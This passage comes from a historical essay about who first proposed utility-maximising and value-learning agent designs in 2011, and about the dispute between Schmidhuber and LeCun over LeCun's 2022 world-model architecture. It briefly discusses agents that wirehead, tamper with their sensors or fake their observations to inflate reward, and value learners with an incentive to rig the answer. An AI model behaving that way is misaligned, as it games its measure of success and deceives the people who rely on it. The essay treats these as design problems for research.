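Dewey thanked him for pointing out the site and said he would have to look at it, which suggests he had not read it before writing the draft. Dewey had already submitted the paper to that year's conference on artificial general intelligence. When the conference accepted it, he had to cut four pages, and he warned that he might be slow to reply.

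Tyler offered the comparison as a first impression of the draft, and at least one of his other first impressions was wrong. On 25 April he told Curt Welch that Dewey had probably failed to see that O-maximisers are also reward maximisers. The next evening, after rereading the draft, he wrote that Dewey had at least considered the point.

By 30 April Bill Hibbard had posted his own objection on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. Tyler called it "almost identical" to one of his. Both men argued, by different routes, that O-maximisers were not a separate kind of agent. They reached nearly the same conclusion within days because both had just read the same draft.

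The conference met in August in Mountain View, California, and its proceedings include Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box. Dewey's published paper lists eight references, including works by Hutter, Russell and Norvig, and Yudkowsky, and two papers by Steve Omohundro, but nothing by Tyler or Hibbard. On 1 September Hibbard submitted *Model-based Utility Functions*, which cites both Dewey's paper and Ring and Orseau's.

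### Forecasting first

Tyler summed up "forecasting first" as "wisdom before action". He expected machines to become good at prediction before people relied on them to act. In the heated house, the householder could check a weather forecaster's predictions for a whole winter before anyone connected it to the boiler. Tyler thought this separation would let engineers solve the problem of machine intelligence one part at a time. That might slow the transition, which he welcomed, but the separation also made machine intelligence look closer and left less time to prepare.

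Forecasting first is therefore mainly a claim about the order in which people will build things, while Dewey's formula specifies how a finished agent chooses. The two are compatible because the formula separates the predictor P from the utility function U, so engineers could build P first. But they could do the same with AIXI, whose predictor ξ is also separate from its choice rule. The connection Tyler saw is real, but it doesn't distinguish an O-maximiser from the reward maximiser it was supposed to replace.

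### Hay's talk of 2005

Dewey's formula has an earlier source than this exchange. Hay (2005), in *Optimal Agents*, the slides for a talk on 27 September of that year, defined AI as "making things that achieve what we want". Designers first choose an effect e that they care about, such as the temperature of a room over time, and a function U that scores it. The agent then values a complete history h of inputs and outputs at

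E[U | h] = Σ P(e | h) × U(e),

and works back from these values to its next action, as AIXI does. Hay's dissertation, also from 2005, developed the same theory and discussed AIXI as one application.

One example in the talk was a thermostat whose utility is minus the sum of the squared differences between the room temperature and the set temperature. If the set temperature is 20°C and the room is at 18°C, 20°C and 21°C on three occasions, the utility is −(4 + 0 + 1) = −5. Hay assumed a perfect thermometer, so the agent could calculate its utility directly from the readings, but anyone who tampered with the thermometer could fool it.

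His next example, which uses the Game of Life, doesn't have this weakness. In this simulation, fixed rules determine which cells on a grid live or die at each step, and some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. Hay's agent observes and controls only parts of the grid, but its utility is the number of gliders on all of it. The agent has to infer the hidden cells from what it has seen and done, and it calculates utility from the inferred grid. Hibbard's 2011 formula has the same form.

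Hibbard's claim to novelty holds up in the comparison because he stated it narrowly. *Model-based Utility Functions* distinguishes three situations. If designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can write the utility function in terms of a model that they supply. If they know nothing about it, they can't write one. The physical world falls in between. For that case, Hibbard proposed giving the agent specifications, such as a person's name, address and photographs, which it would match to structures in the model it learns. He acknowledged that utility functions over supplied models were already common, and claimed only that his proposal for agents that learn their models was new. He named one forerunner, his own suggestion from 2008 that superintelligent machines should first learn to recognise humans and their emotions. Hay's gliders fall under the supplied-model case, since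 the rules of the game are known.

Hay also argued against reward, because people don't judge an agent's success by how much reward it received. Reward therefore works only as long as it is reliably tied to what they do care about. He compared training by reward to controlling a drug addict's supply, but added that it was really like neither that nor raising a child. For future research, he suggested agents that learn people's utility function, perhaps by placing another agent in the environment whose utility the first has to discover and carry out. This resembles an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and Russell defined eleven years later, but Hay gave no formula for it and warned that the problem wasn't trivial to formalise.

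He identified a difficulty that Dewey's value learner would later share. An agent can test its predictions of the next input at every step and learn from its errors, but it generally can't test its inference about the effect, because it never observes the effect directly. In the house, the controller can use each morning's reading to correct its weather model, but it has no reading of whether the householder was comfortable.

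Dewey openly built on this work. His draft followed Hay in running the calculation to a final step m and in scoring inferred outcomes. The published paper cites Hay but scores histories directly. Between the two versions, on 27 April, Welch wrote on Usenet that separate outcomes were pointless because the average over them is itself a function of the history. Dewey had answered an earlier message from Welch, so he may have seen this one and changed the paper because of it. He may also have made the change because he had to cut four pages.

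### Who had which part

| | Designers' utility function in place of reward | Warning about reward-driven agents | Agents that fake their observations | Learning the utility function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay, 2005 | Formula, for any chosen effect | Prose | – | Prose, as future work |
| Tyler, before May 2011 by his own account | Prose and diagrams | Prose | Prose, in an undated essay | – |
| Dewey, April to August 2011 | Formula, for histories | Extended argument | A remark on tampered sensors | Formula |
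| Ring and Orseau, August 2011 | Formulas for three kinds of agent | Semi-formal argument | Formula | – |
| Hibbard, September 2011 | Formula, for a learned model | Discusses Dewey's argument | Formula and examples | Prose, from 2008 |

The diagram in Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook already used a predictive model and a utility function to choose an action, so nobody in the table was first to combine them. If Tyler's diagrams showed the same parts, they restated the textbook's design. A block diagram also leaves some important matters open, such as whether the agent foresees the effects of rewriting its own utility function.

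Tyler's writing on wireheading is better evidence for his claim. His first condition, that an agent should judge changes to its goals by its present goals, also stops Dewey's O-maximiser from rewriting its table. But Tyler credited this solution to others, writing that Yudkowsky had "pioneered and promoted" the idea of an agent that defends its goals and that Omohundro had reached a similar position. Dewey cites both men, so Tyler and Dewey agree on this point largely because they drew on the same sources.

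His second condition, that the goals must accurately represent the intended state of affairs, went further than Dewey's draft. Discussing the draft, Tyler said that "fake utility" was the more obvious danger for utility maximisers. Hibbard's formula at least partly addressed this danger a few months later.

All of them also knew AIXI. Hay, Dewey and Hibbard cite Hutter. Ring and Orseau treat AIXI as a special case of their reward maximiser, and *Essays*, the index of Tyler's site Lotus Artificial Life, lists "On AIXI". Tyler may have taken the word "cybernetic" for his diagrams from a section of Hutter's report titled "The Cybernetic Agent Model". The rewards in Hutter's formula are easy to replace with another utility function. Peter de Blanc had done so in July 2009 in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, and Dewey thanks him in his published paper.

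There is no sign that Dewey copied Tyler, but the two weren't fully independent either. Both started from AIXI and the same few authors, so their agreement on the O-maximiser may only reflect what they had read. If people with quite different starting points had all arrived at it, that would be some evidence that the problem itself leads to this design.

### LeCun's architecture and Schmidhuber's complaint

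Eleven years later, far better-known people had a similar argument. In June 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which proposed an agent built from six modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a short-term memory keeps track of it. A world model predicts the results of a series of actions. A cost module scores the predicted states, an actor searches for the actions with the lowest total cost, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

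The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is built in and training doesn't change it, like pain or hunger in an animal. A trainable critic estimates future intrinsic cost beyond the range the model can usefully predict. LeCun made the modules differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost. Suppose u units of heat bring a room to 14 + 2u degrees, the target is 20, and the cost is (6 − 2u)² + u², where the first term measures discomfort and the second measures fuel use. At u = 0, the cost falls at a rate of 24 per unit of heat, so the actor increases u. It stops at u = 2.4, where the slope is zero and the room is at 18.8 degrees. This method can tune a whole sequence of actions at once, whereas the householder's controller compares two options from a table.

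LeCun's world model also leaves some details out of its predictions. In his joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, one network compresses the present input into a short description, another compresses a later input, and the model predicts the second description from the first. A camera outside the house records every moving leaf, but the description could leave out the leaves and keep the frost. The networks could learn to give every input the same description, which would make prediction easy but useless, so training has to keep the descriptions informative as well as predictable.

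The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber co-edited the volume containing Dewey's paper and had been a director of the Swiss institute where Hutter wrote his report on AIXI. In July 2022 he published a critique, claiming in its title that LeCun's paper "rehashes but does not cite essential work of 1990-2015". Much of that work was his own. The comparison below includes the parts with the clearest precedents in his work.

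| LeCun, 2022 | Schmidhuber's earlier work | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A neural network that learns to predict the next inputs (1990) | LeCun's predicts compressed descriptions |
| Intrinsic cost | Pain and pleasure signals among the inputs, which the model also predicts (1990) | LeCun's is a fixed part of the agent |
| Actor | A controller network that improves by using the model to trace the effects of its actions (1990) | LeCun's can also search for actions at the moment of decision |
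| Planning at several levels | A network that proposes sub-goals (1990–91) | LeCun's higher levels predict in more abstract terms |
| Joint embedding | Two networks that learn matching but informative descriptions of different inputs, with Daniel Prelinger (1993) | LeCun uses the idea to build a world model for planning |

The two designs overlap substantially, especially in the first three rows. Schmidhuber's 1990 report, *Making the World Differentiable*, used a learned model to calculate how the controller should change, much as LeCun's actor uses one to calculate how its actions should change. The difference that mattered to Dewey is in the row on cost. The 1990 controller receives pain and pleasure signals as inputs, so it is a reward maximiser, whereas LeCun's agent scores predicted states with its own function. Whether LeCun's agent would fake its observations depends on whether that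 function scores sensor readings or what the agent infers from them.

LeCun had already disclaimed priority for nearly all the ideas in his paper and presented it as a proposal for fitting them together. In his reply to Schmidhuber's critique, which had about 160 references, he declined to argue about who had invented what. He asked for four or five publications that contained his paper's main contributions, which he listed as the complete architecture, JEPA, a way of training it, and its use for planning at several levels.

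Schmidhuber and LeCun both had a point. A general disclaimer doesn't replace citing the closest precedents, because it gives readers no earlier work to consult, and the 1990 report is an obvious precedent for the world model and controller. But a list of 160 references doesn't show which of them contains the assembled design, and LeCun's request was a reasonable way to find out. Schmidhuber's 1990 system also had precedents, as he acknowledges. In 1989, for instance, Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow trained one network to simulate a truck with a trailer, then used it to train a second network to back the truck up to a loading dock.

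LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops world models, so the origins of these designs are now of commercial interest too.

### What should earn credit

The sociologist Robert Merton thought such cases were normal. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he argued that most discoveries are "multiples", made independently by two or more people, and that many apparent exceptions would have been multiples if other researchers hadn't stopped work when they saw the result in print. With Elinor Barber he studied 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had between four and nine. The discoveries fell within a single year in about a fifth of the multiples and were ten or more years apart in about a third.

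Merton later warned against finding a forerunner for everything. He separated true rediscoveries, in which the later idea is the same as the earlier one or does the same job, from two weaker relations. An anticipation overlaps with the later idea but doesn't draw out the same consequences. An adumbration only foreshadows it vaguely. His distinctions help with 2011 because the answer varies from part to part:

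- The O-maximiser's choice rule was already in Hay's talk. Dewey cited Hay, so he has no debt outstanding.
- Tyler's wirehead analysis is at least an anticipation of Dewey's argument about agents that keep their goals. On faked observations he saw a problem that Dewey's draft left open.
- Hay's suggestion of agents that learn people's utility function, like Yudkowsky's earlier proposals in prose, anticipates the value learner. Dewey turned the idea into a formula, which others could then examine for flaws such as the incentive to rig the answer.

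It seems fairer to credit people for the specific thing they contributed, whether a problem, a design or a proof, and to say which it was, than to credit only the first idea or only formulas. Giving all the credit to whoever had an idea first would reward vague suggestions, since a sentence about machines learning human values is easy to write. If only formulas counted, Tyler's planet-cooling machine would get no credit, though it exposed a weakness that is easy to miss in a formula for scoring histories. By the fairer standard, Dewey could have briefly acknowledged Tyler's work on wireheading, since he had learned of the site months before publication, but he didn't owe Tyler credit for the O-maximiser.

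Credit depends heavily on where people publish. *Value Learning*, a LessWrong wiki article, states that Dewey suggested value learning in 2011, and academic papers also cite him for it. Dewey did suggest the formula that year, but Hay had suggested the idea six years earlier in a student talk. When several people do similar work, the most eminent tends to get the credit, a related pattern that Merton called the Matthew effect after the Gospel line that those who have will receive more. Dewey wasn't eminent in 2011, but appearing in conference proceedings gave his paper some of the same advantage over work on a personal website.

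Some of that advantage is deserved, because a paper is easier to check. Hibbard's article gives its submission and acceptance dates. Tyler's essay gives no dates, and he moved several of his pages to a different site. Usenet dates messages more precisely than a journal does, to the second, but some stored copies of other discussions from 2011 have lost the commenters' names. Even people who had made an argument themselves could prefer to cite a paper. One reader of Dewey's draft, whose position matches Tyler's, had insisted "for years" that a utility maximiser can mimic any computable agent. He wrote that Dewey's proof looked essentially the same as his own, and he welcomed the paper as somewhere to send doubters. According to a later critic, the proof is only in the draft, so doubters wouldn't find it in the published paper.

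Tyler did eventually appear in an academic author's acknowledgements. Hibbard thanked him, among others, for suggestions on his 2014 book about ethical AI.
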